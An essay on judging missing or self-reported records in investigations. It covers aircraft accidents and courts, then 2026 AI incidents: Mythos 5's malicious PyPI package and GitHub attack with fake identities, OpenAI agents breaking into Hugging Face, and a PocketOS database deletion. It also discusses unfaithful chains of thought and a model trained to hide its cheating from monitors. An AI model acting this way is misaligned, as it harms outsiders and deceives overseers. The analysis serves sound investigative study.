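An accident can also destroy its own record, as when the Dali's blackout cut power to part of the ship's recorder. Such a loss can be good evidence about the accident, since recorders often stop when something breaks, but it is hardly evidence about anyone's honesty.

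Other records were never made. After the TWA crash, for example, the FBI didn't tape its interviews. People who expect trouble have a reason to avoid making a record, perhaps by phoning when they would normally write, and this is much harder to detect than shredding.

Finally, someone with a stake in the outcome may withhold or destroy a record. The Post Office resisted disclosing Fujitsu's error log, which later badly damaged its case. A gap of this kind does count against whoever caused it, but investigators usually have to decide whether a gap is of this kind.

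Investigators can use the likelihood ratio to judge how much a missing record should raise their suspicion. Suppose they think it equally likely that a company's staff did or did not switch off an alarm, and then learn that the log is missing. If such logs go missing 30 per cent of the time when they would incriminate the company and 10 per cent of the time when they would not, the log's absence is three times as likely if the staff switched off the alarm, and the probability that they did rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If the rates are 30 and 25 per cent, it rises to only about 55 per cent. These figures, and those in the next paragraph, are invented.

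Careless record-keeping protects guilty companies because it makes a missing record weaker evidence against them. Suppose a company loses a quarter of its logs by accident and destroys one in five of the surviving logs that would incriminate it. If an investigator initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular log was incriminating, finding it missing raises that chance to about 62 per cent. If the company lost only 1 per cent of its logs by accident but destroyed incriminating ones at the same rate, the chance would rise to about 95 per cent. Rules that make companies keep good records are therefore useful even when a record disappears, because accidental loss is a less believable explanation.

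### SilkAir 185

On 19 December 1997 a SilkAir Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore dived from 35,000 feet into the Musi river in Sumatra, killing all 104 people aboard. Both of its recorders had stopped before the dive. According to the official report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, *Aircraft Accident Report SilkAir Flight MI 185* (2000), the voice recording ended at 4:05 p.m. local time. The flight data recorder stopped just over six minutes later, and the aircraft began to descend about 35 seconds after that. Radar tracked it down to 19,500 feet.

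The crash caused some of the gaps. It broke open the data recorder and damaged about eight centimetres of tape, which held the last 6.3 seconds of data. Searchers recovered 73 per cent of the aircraft by weight, mostly in small pieces, and never found the cockpit instrument panel. But none of this damage can explain why the recorders stopped while the aircraft was cruising normally.

Investigators considered how the SilkAir voice recorder could have lost power. The data recorder used the same electrical supply and kept running, so the supply had not failed. In tests on similar aircraft, a short circuit or an overload made a noise that the voice recorder captured before it stopped, but the SilkAir recording contained no such noise. That left two main possibilities, a broken wire or a person disconnecting the recorder, and investigators could not distinguish between them from the recording.

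The Indonesian committee could not explain why either recorder had stopped or why the aircraft had dived. It concluded that the investigation had found "no evidence to explain the cause of the accident".

The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American-built, thought the evidence pointed to deliberate action. In comments that Indonesia printed with the report, it argued that two unrelated wires were extremely unlikely to break within minutes of each other and affect only the recorders. In June 1997 the captain, Tsu Way Ming, had disconnected a voice recorder to preserve a conversation with a co-pilot. He reconnected it before the flight, but lost his post as an instructor over the incident. In simulations, no single failure of the flight controls or autopilot reproduced the dive recorded on radar, but sustained inputs from the cockpit did. The stabiliser, the part of the tail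 that sets the aircraft's balance, was at the nose-down limit of the pilots' electric control.

The committee answered nearly all of these points by saying there was no evidence. For example, it accepted that someone might have disconnected the voice recorder, but saw nothing to suggest it. The committee expected too much of any single piece of evidence. Ruling out a short circuit and an overload made each remaining explanation more probable, including deliberate disconnection. Broken wires were still possible, but both recorders would have had to stop by coincidence, whereas one person could have stopped them both.

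The NTSB overstated some points too. To show that the data recorder's power supply had not failed, it relied partly on a radar transponder that kept working during the dive. But the aircraft had two transponders on different power supplies, and no record showed which was in use. The NTSB's comparison with two unrelated breaks also leaves out the possibility that a single fault spread behind the panel and nobody found it. Such a fault seems unlikely, since the first officer sounded normal on the radio five minutes after the voice recording ended, but it would be less of a coincidence than two unrelated breaks.

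The NTSB's evidence about the captain's state of mind was weaker. It cited setbacks at work and money trouble, while the committee cited a later review by PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found that his assets exceeded his debts. A mortgage insurance policy took effect on the day of the crash, but his lender had required it and the insurer had chosen the date. According to the Singapore High Court (2001), police found no motive or suicidal tendencies in the crew. The recorders are good evidence that someone acted deliberately and weaker evidence that it was the captain, but they are almost no evidence of why.

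The two bodies also argued about a gap in the report. The NTSB complained that Indonesia had left out much of what an international working group had agreed about the pilots. The committee answered that newer information had superseded the group's findings, and that Annex 13 requires investigators to omit private details that don't bear on the analysis. Andrzej Jeziorski, writing for Flight International, called the report "evasive and worthless". He recalled that the committee's chairman had said in 1999 that he was worried about making enemies. That worry could explain the report's caution, though a committee without it might also have hesitated to accuse a dead man on this evidence.

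In 2004 a Los Angeles jury reached a third conclusion, blaming defects in the rudder controls. It ordered their manufacturer, Parker Hannifin, to pay $43.6 million to the families of three victims, according to Drives & Controls' *US jury blames Parker for plane crash*. Aviation Week's *SilkAir Ruling Could Lead to Tort Reform* suggested the verdict might prompt a change to the law that keeps the NTSB's findings out of such trials. FlightGlobal's *Rudder actuator supplier to fight verdict over 737 crash* reports that Boeing had settled before the trial. Parker called itself "incredulous" but settled during its appeal, according to its own lawyers in Jones Day's *Parker Hannifin settles during appeal claims filed in wake of SilkAir crash* (2005).

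The rudder theory was plausible because a faulty rudder valve had brought down another 737, USAir 427. With no flight data from the dive, Parker had no recording to show that this rudder had worked. But the Indonesian committee found no sign that the rudder unit was faulty before impact, and a jammed rudder did not reproduce the radar track. A rudder fault also doesn't explain why the recorders stopped, and it is unclear how the jury accounted for that.

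### MH370

Investigators of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 have even less from the aircraft, but they do have a record that a satellite company made. The Boeing 777 disappeared from air traffic controllers' screens on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people aboard. For hours afterwards, its satellite terminal exchanged short automatic signals with a ground station, mostly about once an hour. The last came at 8:19 a.m. Malaysian time.

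These signals did not include a position, but the time each one took to travel gave the aircraft's distance from the satellite, which placed it on a large ring on the earth's surface. The signals' frequency also shifted slightly with the aircraft's motion, and these shifts fitted a flight to the south much better than one to the north. Analysts combined the rings with the aircraft's likely speeds and fuel, and concluded that it had come down in the southern Indian Ocean near the last ring.

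The signals from MH370 did not show who was flying it or why. The Rakyat Post's *12 Years Since MH370 Disappeared, Here’s The Search Update So Far* (2026) recounts that official investigators reported in July 2018 that someone had probably taken the aircraft off course deliberately, but that they could not determine who. Debris confirms that the aircraft crashed but has not revealed the cause.

Australia led a search for flight MH370 that lasted until January 2017, and the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity searched again in 2018. Neither found the wreck. Ocean Infinity surveyed about 7,571 square kilometres of a new 15,000-square-kilometre area over 28 days between March 2025 and January 2026, also without success, according to KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight* (2026). It resumed work on 6 December 2026. Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of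 search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) reports that the company will search intermittently for a total of 60 days, with about 7,429 square kilometres left to cover. Malaysia will pay the company $70 million if it finds the wreckage and nothing otherwise, according to Hindustan Times' *Search for long-missing flight MH370 resumes* (2026).

Finding the recorders might not settle the cause. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and the aircraft flew for much longer than that after turning off course. Unless the recorder lost power early, it will have recorded over the conversation that investigators most want to hear. The data recorder holds about 25 hours and should be much more useful for establishing what the aircraft did, if its memory has survived more than twelve years under water.

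### When courts assume the worst

Courts have long had a way to handle missing evidence when they know who had it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury to assume the jewel had been of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it. This adverse inference was fair because the goldsmith could have corrected it by producing the jewel.

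Modern courts are more cautious, since companies hold vast numbers of records and lose some of them innocently. Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has allowed a federal judge to tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only under these conditions:

- The party should have preserved the records because a lawsuit had begun or was foreseeable.
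- It lost them by failing to take reasonable steps.
- Nobody can restore them or replace them from another source.
- The party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

If the party was only careless and the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order milder remedies, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. Some federal courts used to allow the full inference for negligence, arguing that the careless party should bear the risk. That rule may be fair, and it encourages better record-keeping, but it doesn't make the inference more likely to be true, because a company that deletes everything after 30 days loses helpful records as well as harmful ones.

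Requiring intent can also let a guilty party escape, because intent is hard to prove without the kind of record that is missing. If the plaintiffs' experts had not recovered Tesla's crash snapshot, the jury could have heard such an instruction only if the judge had accepted the plaintiffs' accusation of bad faith. Tesla says she rejected it.

### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

Economists have a stronger argument for suspicion, which applies even if nobody destroyed any records. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, both mainly about sellers who know how good their product is. In their models, a seller can prove the product's quality or say nothing, but cannot lie. They showed that buyers should then assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

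The same reasoning applies to companies reporting on an accident. Suppose readers would grade each company's log from 1 (very damaging) to 5 (fully clearing the company), and all five grades are equally common. If readers gave silent companies the average grade of 3, companies with a 4 or 5 would publish their logs. The silent companies would then average 2, so those with a 3 would publish as well. That would leave an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish, and readers could conclude that any company still silent had a 1.

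Outsiders can infer that a company's unpublished log contains bad news only if publishing is cheap, outsiders can verify the log, and everyone knows that the company has it. Ronald Dye examined in 1985 what happens when investors are unsure whether a manager has any information to disclose. Some managers are then silent because they have nothing to report, so investors can't tell which ones are withholding bad news.

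Suppose half the companies in the example have no log, and their true grades are as varied as the others'. Companies with a log still publish if their grade is 3 or better, but those with a 1 or 2 now stay silent. The average grade of all the silent companies is about 2.6, so a company with a 2 gains by hiding it, and readers cannot fairly give every silent company a 1.

A company with a damaging log therefore benefits if people believe the log never existed. Tesla told the plaintiffs that the car had never sent a snapshot. This was false, and whether or not Tesla knew that, the statement gave them an innocent explanation for the missing data. Such statements can be hard to judge because, as Wityak's clients show, even a company that answers honestly may not know what it has stored.

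People may be too trusting even when they know the evidence exists. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one participant saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a second, who then guessed the number. The second participant earned more for an accurate guess, and the first earned more if the guess was high. Nobody could lie, and both knew that the first participant had seen the number, so by Grossman and Milgrom's argument silence should have meant a very low number.

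In the experiment, participants usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Those who had to guess a hidden number guessed too high on average, unless they had repeatedly learned the true number after earlier rounds. Readers of accident reports seldom get such feedback, because second investigations are rare.

The stakes in the experiment were small, but studies of cinema audiences provide similar evidence. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied films that distributors had not shown to critics before release. These films tended to be worse than average, yet they earned roughly 10 to 30 per cent more at the American box office than comparable films that critics had reviewed in advance. Many filmgoers apparently didn't ask why there were no reviews. In a trial, a lawyer will point out a missing record, so jurors may well make the opposite mistake and read too much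 into its absence.

### What a report can do about gaps

A report should first describe the gaps in its records. For every important record, readers need to know when it starts and stops, who held it, and whether it was lost or never made. They also need to know who searched for it and where, because "no such record exists" often means only that a search failed. Indonesia's report on the SilkAir crash did much of this well. It gave the time each recorder stopped to a tenth of a second, along with how much tape the crash had damaged and which parts of the cockpit were missing.

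The authors can then work out how much the gap could matter. If a plant has kept 90 of its last 100 shift logs, and 9 of them record an ignored alarm, staff ignored the alarm on at least 9 shifts and at most 19. (These figures are also invented.) A conclusion that holds at both ends of that range doesn't depend on the missing logs. Physical evidence can also narrow a gap. SilkAir's tail began to break up after the last radar return, but investigators estimated that this happened between 5,000 and 12,000 feet, based on where the pieces landed and calculations of the forces on the tail.

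The best remedy for a missing or damaged record is a copy held by someone else, preferably someone with no stake in the result. Air traffic control's tape showed that SilkAir's first officer was in the cockpit about a minute and a half before the dive, and investigators could trace MH370's route only because a satellite company had kept its own logs. Similarly, investigators can check whether an AI agent's transcript is complete by comparing it with the logs of the servers the agent contacted. They should ask for such copies within days, because the companies that hold them overwrite their logs too.

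## An AI system's stated reasons

Investigators of an AI agent's failure usually have a fuller record than those who studied SilkAir 185 or MH370. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself over many steps, and the software that runs it stores a transcript of each run: the agent's inputs, reasoning text, actions and results. The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what the model writes before it acts or answers, and it often describes in plain English what the model is about to do and why.

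The software around an AI model logs the model's actions and their results in the transcript, whatever the model writes. Unless someone has falsified the transcript, investigators can treat these entries much like data from a flight recorder. There is no such independent record of the model's reasoning. The chain of thought is written by the model whose conduct is in question, so it is closer to testimony.

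A model's chain of thought has an advantage over most testimony, because the model writes it before anyone knows how the run will end. It can also affect what happens, since the model reads its own reasoning when it chooses the next step. But a model may leave out what influenced its choice, or give a reason that had no effect on it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer or action.

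### Explanations after the event

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS and afterwards "confessed". When a model explains something it did earlier, it writes new text based on the question and whatever part of the transcript is still in its context. If the chain of thought gave no reason for the deletion, the model largely has to infer one, as a stranger reading the same transcript would. A person who confesses, by contrast, can draw on a memory of the decision, though questioning can change that memory.

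An agent's confession is also a poor statement against interest, because the agent has no job or freedom to lose. Developers train models to give answers that people like, and someone who has just lost a database probably expects an apology. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent would accept blame 95 per cent of the time if it had ignored a clear instruction and 80 per cent of the time if its instructions had been ambiguous. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so the confession is very weak evidence that the agent ignored a clear instruction.

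A confession can still give investigators something to check. If the agent names a rule it broke, they can look for that rule in its instructions. But a confession may also tempt them to stop investigating before they ask who gave the agent the power to delete the database.

### Anthropic's two accounts

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, and called the incidents closer to operational failures.

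The models' reasoning often did refer to the internet as simulated. The explanation in the July account also suited Anthropic, since a configuration mistake is easier to fix than a model willing to attack strangers. That makes the account self-serving, though nothing suggests it was insincere.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the explanation. The company regretted its strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and their recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

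Anthropic's second account was worse for the company, which The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes as heading for a stock market listing. The account was therefore partly a statement against interest. But Anthropic also had less to gain from maintaining its first account by then, because it had agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the same incidents.

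Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all apparently belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

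Anthropic used four methods to find out whether Mythos 5 really believed all this was a simulation: reading its chain of thought, asking it follow-up questions, rerunning it on edited transcripts, and examining its internal states.

### Reading the reasoning

Mythos 5 had a reason to expect a simulation, because the exercise began in one. It then explained away nearly every sign that it was no longer in one. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors. At one point it wrote that a sign-up page's defences seemed to belong to the real internet. In the next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that the internet was probably simulated and carried on.

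Reading the transcript is not enough to tell whether this was an honest mistake, so Anthropic showed each tool result, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly said this in its reasoning after about 1 per cent of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation after 72 per cent, and did not address the question after the other 27 per cent.

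The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But even among the actions where the original model's reasoning included an answer, it described the evidence as real less than 2 per cent of the time. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something in the context of the run led it to interpret them differently.

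A reasonable observer who expected a simulation would also discount signs of the real internet, but only up to a point. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign is four times as likely on the real internet (figures invented). After one sign, a simulation is still very likely, but after five independent signs, the real internet is more likely by about 10 to 1. The model avoided this conclusion by assuming an increasingly elaborate simulation, which could explain any sign. It never systematically tested that assumption.

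In another of the incidents, an internal research model ran tests and reasoned at length about whether the system was real, but still concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It treated 31 per cent of the evidence from that stretch of reasoning as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model treated 66 per cent that way.

This method is limited because a model's transcript doesn't include everything that influences the model. If a transcript doesn't mention a doubt, that is only weak evidence that the doubt played no part.

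### Asking the model

In the second method, investigators cut the transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question from a human and record the model's answer. This is like interviewing a witness in the middle of the accident, and investigators can repeat it as often as they like without affecting what happened.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that they might. The share fell to around 15 per cent by about the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package. It then jumped to about 40 per cent after a compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long transcript with a summary. The model's answer probably depended heavily on which text was in front of it, since it seems unlikely that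 it had suddenly learned something about the world.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. It did so in 27 per cent of those answers, compared with 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, so most answers in both cases acknowledged no harm. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it writes to humans. That may be right, but the promise of privacy could also work as a leading question, because it implies that there is something to admit.

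When the model admitted a small risk, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56 per cent of cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. Contradictory answers like these cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed.

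Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, changed its answer under more specific questioning. It had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When asked whether it was authorised to use the system, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The second question was fair, but it made the expected answer fairly obvious. The same caution applies to the PocketOS "confession", because a model's admission may reflect the question it was asked more than what was going on when it acted.

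### Changing the evidence

The third method, resampling, comes closest to a counterfactual test. Investigators rerun the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often with the evidence edited, to see whether its behaviour changes. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that weakened this belief should have made attacks less common.

Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed itself to the malicious package, adding realistic details such as certificate information from live systems. Other reruns included a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The results were as follows:

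| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| None | Wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of reruns; acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent |
| Signs of a real system | Wrote that the target might be real in 88 per cent; still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent |
| A flat statement that the server was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route; looked for a simulated way to do it in 22 per cent |
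| A reminder of the task's scope immediately before the next step | Stopped at once in 90 per cent |
| The same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped at once in 40 per cent |

The first two rows are the best evidence against the July account. The edit changed what the model wrote about its situation but hardly affected what it did, so its stated belief probably did not determine its actions. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real PyPI or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

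The third row is important evidence in the model's favour. Mythos 5 did not publish the package when the transcript made it clear that the target was real, so it was not simply indifferent to whether its targets were real. But a model that cared about harming strangers should have stopped without needing to be certain, so Anthropic's word "recklessness" seems fair. The effect of moving the reminder suggests that the model was acting more from momentum than from belief, since a few steps of its own work were often enough to make it disregard an instruction it would otherwise have obeyed.

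Resampling can also support a model's stated reasons. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but part of the exercise. Adding a record that the business had existed for years made no difference, as expected if the model already thought the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 should have checked whether it had permission, but its belief that it had permission was apparently a real cause of the attack.

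Resampling also shows whether the recorded run was typical. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, which looked like good judgment. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Investigators could not rerun the last minutes of EgyptAir 990 to see how often the captain would have returned in time to pull the nose up.

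The reruns still differ from the original event. Another model simulates the results of the agent's actions, and the agent may notice something odd about them. The earlier part of the transcript, with its harmful steps and poor reasoning, also remains, so the agent may simply be continuing the pattern. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the outputs. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will probably be too strict in the other.

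### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's fourth method, interpretability, tries to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it produces text. It uses two tools that don't depend on the model's own account of itself. One turns the activations into a description in ordinary language, and the other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word.

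Both tools found faint signs of doubt in Mythos 5 during actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated. For 44 of 234 such actions, the first tool produced a description like "this is real". The second found signals for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of text positions where the reasoning described a simulation, against 8.2 per cent in comparable passages.

Anthropic rightly calls these results inconclusive. The first tool can invent things, and 44 out of 234 means little unless we know how often it would give the same description of a run that really was simulated. The tool also described Mythos 5 as rationalising in 4 per cent of the answers where it maintained that its actions were harmless. But Mythos 5 was writing an argument for carrying on, so the tool may only have been describing that text.

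Anthropic writes that it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. That experience is a better reason to trust Anthropic's interpretation of the text than to trust the text itself. The resampling seems to be stronger evidence for the change of mind in September, because it didn't rely on the model's own account of what it believed.

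None of the four methods established why Mythos 5 reasoned this way. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on, so the company doubts that training directly rewarded it. The September account therefore explains what the model did, and which changes would have stopped it, much better than it explains where the fault came from.

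### The attack on a GitHub project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same week as Anthropic's first disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

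AISI had left internet access on and the developers' security filters off, so it had a reason to blame the models rather than its own set-up. It acknowledged both choices. It also admitted that some of its instructions had misled the agent into thinking it could solve the task only by going out of bounds, and that nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs.

AISI was more careful about the question that Anthropic got wrong. It wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture". AISI published this only a week after discovering the incident, so the need for speed does not fully excuse Anthropic's overconfidence in July. A company can quickly report what its model did and leave the reasons open.

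AISI and Anthropic both published follow-ups on 23 October. In AISI's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from a compaction just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They inserted up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

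With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 reruns. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing. Twenty-five reruns isn't many, but a model that stopped 11 per cent of the time would continue in all of them only about once in 20 tries. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of the 25. The explicit instruction mostly worked, much as unambiguous notice had in Anthropic's experiments.

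In the experiment, Mythos 5 answered the question about harm in some reruns and carried out the attack in others. The model that attacked had the same information as the one that answered, but nobody had asked it whether the attack would be harmful. The result shows that Mythos 5 could reach the right conclusion when prompted to think about harm, but not that the attacking model had reached that conclusion and ignored it. News reports have made this sound worse than it was. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, writes that the model often acknowledged the risk but continued with the attack, and The Indian Express describes it as agreeing that the attack would be harmful and then going ahead.

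The wording of the question also affected this result. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they would answer, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

The case for calling the reasoning biased rests more on its errors. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the project must be a planted target because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. If the models were simply incompetent, they should make mistakes in both directions, but every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the situation was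 simulated. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did.

Some of the false evidence came from the agent's own record. The original summary used words such as "persona" for real people, so after a compaction the model relied on a summary whose wording already implied the answer. The retracted statement about Hartwig had a similar effect in the Navy's files on the Iowa.

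Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that the model began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of reruns from one point in the transcript, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The attack was therefore not a fluke, and it would probably not have happened with a different model. The open internet connection was also a cause by the same test.

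The two follow-ups agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer ones behaved better. Their agreement is somewhat more credible because the finding about Mythos 5 hurt Anthropic, but the two teams had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so they were not fully independent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that they disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. In AISI's wider evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often.

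Outsiders who want to check such claims need to know which version of the reasoning the investigators saw. AISI had full chains of thought for its analysis of the incident. In the wider evaluation, it had only summarised reasoning for most runs of Mythos 5 and one other model, and it used those runs to count what the models did. To analyse their reasons, it ran a smaller set with the full chains of thought. That was sensible, because a summary can omit the hesitations that investigators are looking for.

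### Are chains of thought faithful?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by slipping hints about the answer into test questions and looking for cases where a model changed its answer to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a chain of thought can look complete and still leave out what decided the answer.

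Following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, though, so a model has little need to write about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a model had to work through the harmful task in writing to do it, it rarely managed to hide what it was doing unless the researchers gave it considerable help. Agents that spend hours on a complicated plan are closer to this case, so their chains of thought should be a fairly good guide to what they planned and which facts they had noticed, even if they are a worse guide to why the plan seemed acceptable.

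The 2026 incidents fit that pattern quite well. Mythos 5 wrote down how it planned to get its package installed. The text in a model's reasoning can also control what it does. When Anthropic began the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed away in every rerun, but it never backed away when the statement said the internet was simulated. Researchers wrote those statements, so the result doesn't prove that the model's own words are faithful.

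A model's stated reasoning can also give a warning that its behaviour doesn't. In the wider evaluation by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, not that doing so would be harmful or out of bounds. Of its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The Astra figure is hard to interpret, because Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Even so, GPT-5.5's lack of attempts would have been more reassuring to someone who hadn't read its reasons.

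Järviniemi and colleagues admit that they relied heavily on text from the models they were investigating and had no clear way to verify it. They also call that text "crucial in enabling us to analyse and understand this incident at all". Both points are fair, and they apply equally to the accounts of most human witnesses.

Biased reasoning is a more serious problem for automatic monitors than for investigators who have months to work. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads chains of thought after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

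Developers can also make a model's stated reasoning less reliable by trying to improve it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its chain of thought showed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. The model went on cheating but often stopped writing about it. An innocent-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to produce one, and outsiders may not know whether the developer did.

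## Investigating the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Outsiders who want to know how a developer trained a model, or what its agents did, usually depend on records that the developer supplies. That reliance was tested in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Within seven weeks, Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers had all published accounts of the incident.

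The accounts agree on the outline. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to use a specific software flaw to break into a target program. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. From 11 to 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.

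### How the story changed

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before the company knew who had attacked it. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events that pointed to an autonomous AI system, but they wrote that they did not know which model was behind it.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It did not say how many agents were involved. It wrote that the models seemed "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to get the test's solutions. It also called its test environment "highly isolated" and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally.

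That last claim gave the wrong impression. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that the alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected the two attacks the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI also discloses in the report that staff had found signs on 5 July that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Some gaps are excusable in a statement written two days after the alert, but OpenAI's incident responders had by then known about the Artifactory compromise for more than two weeks.

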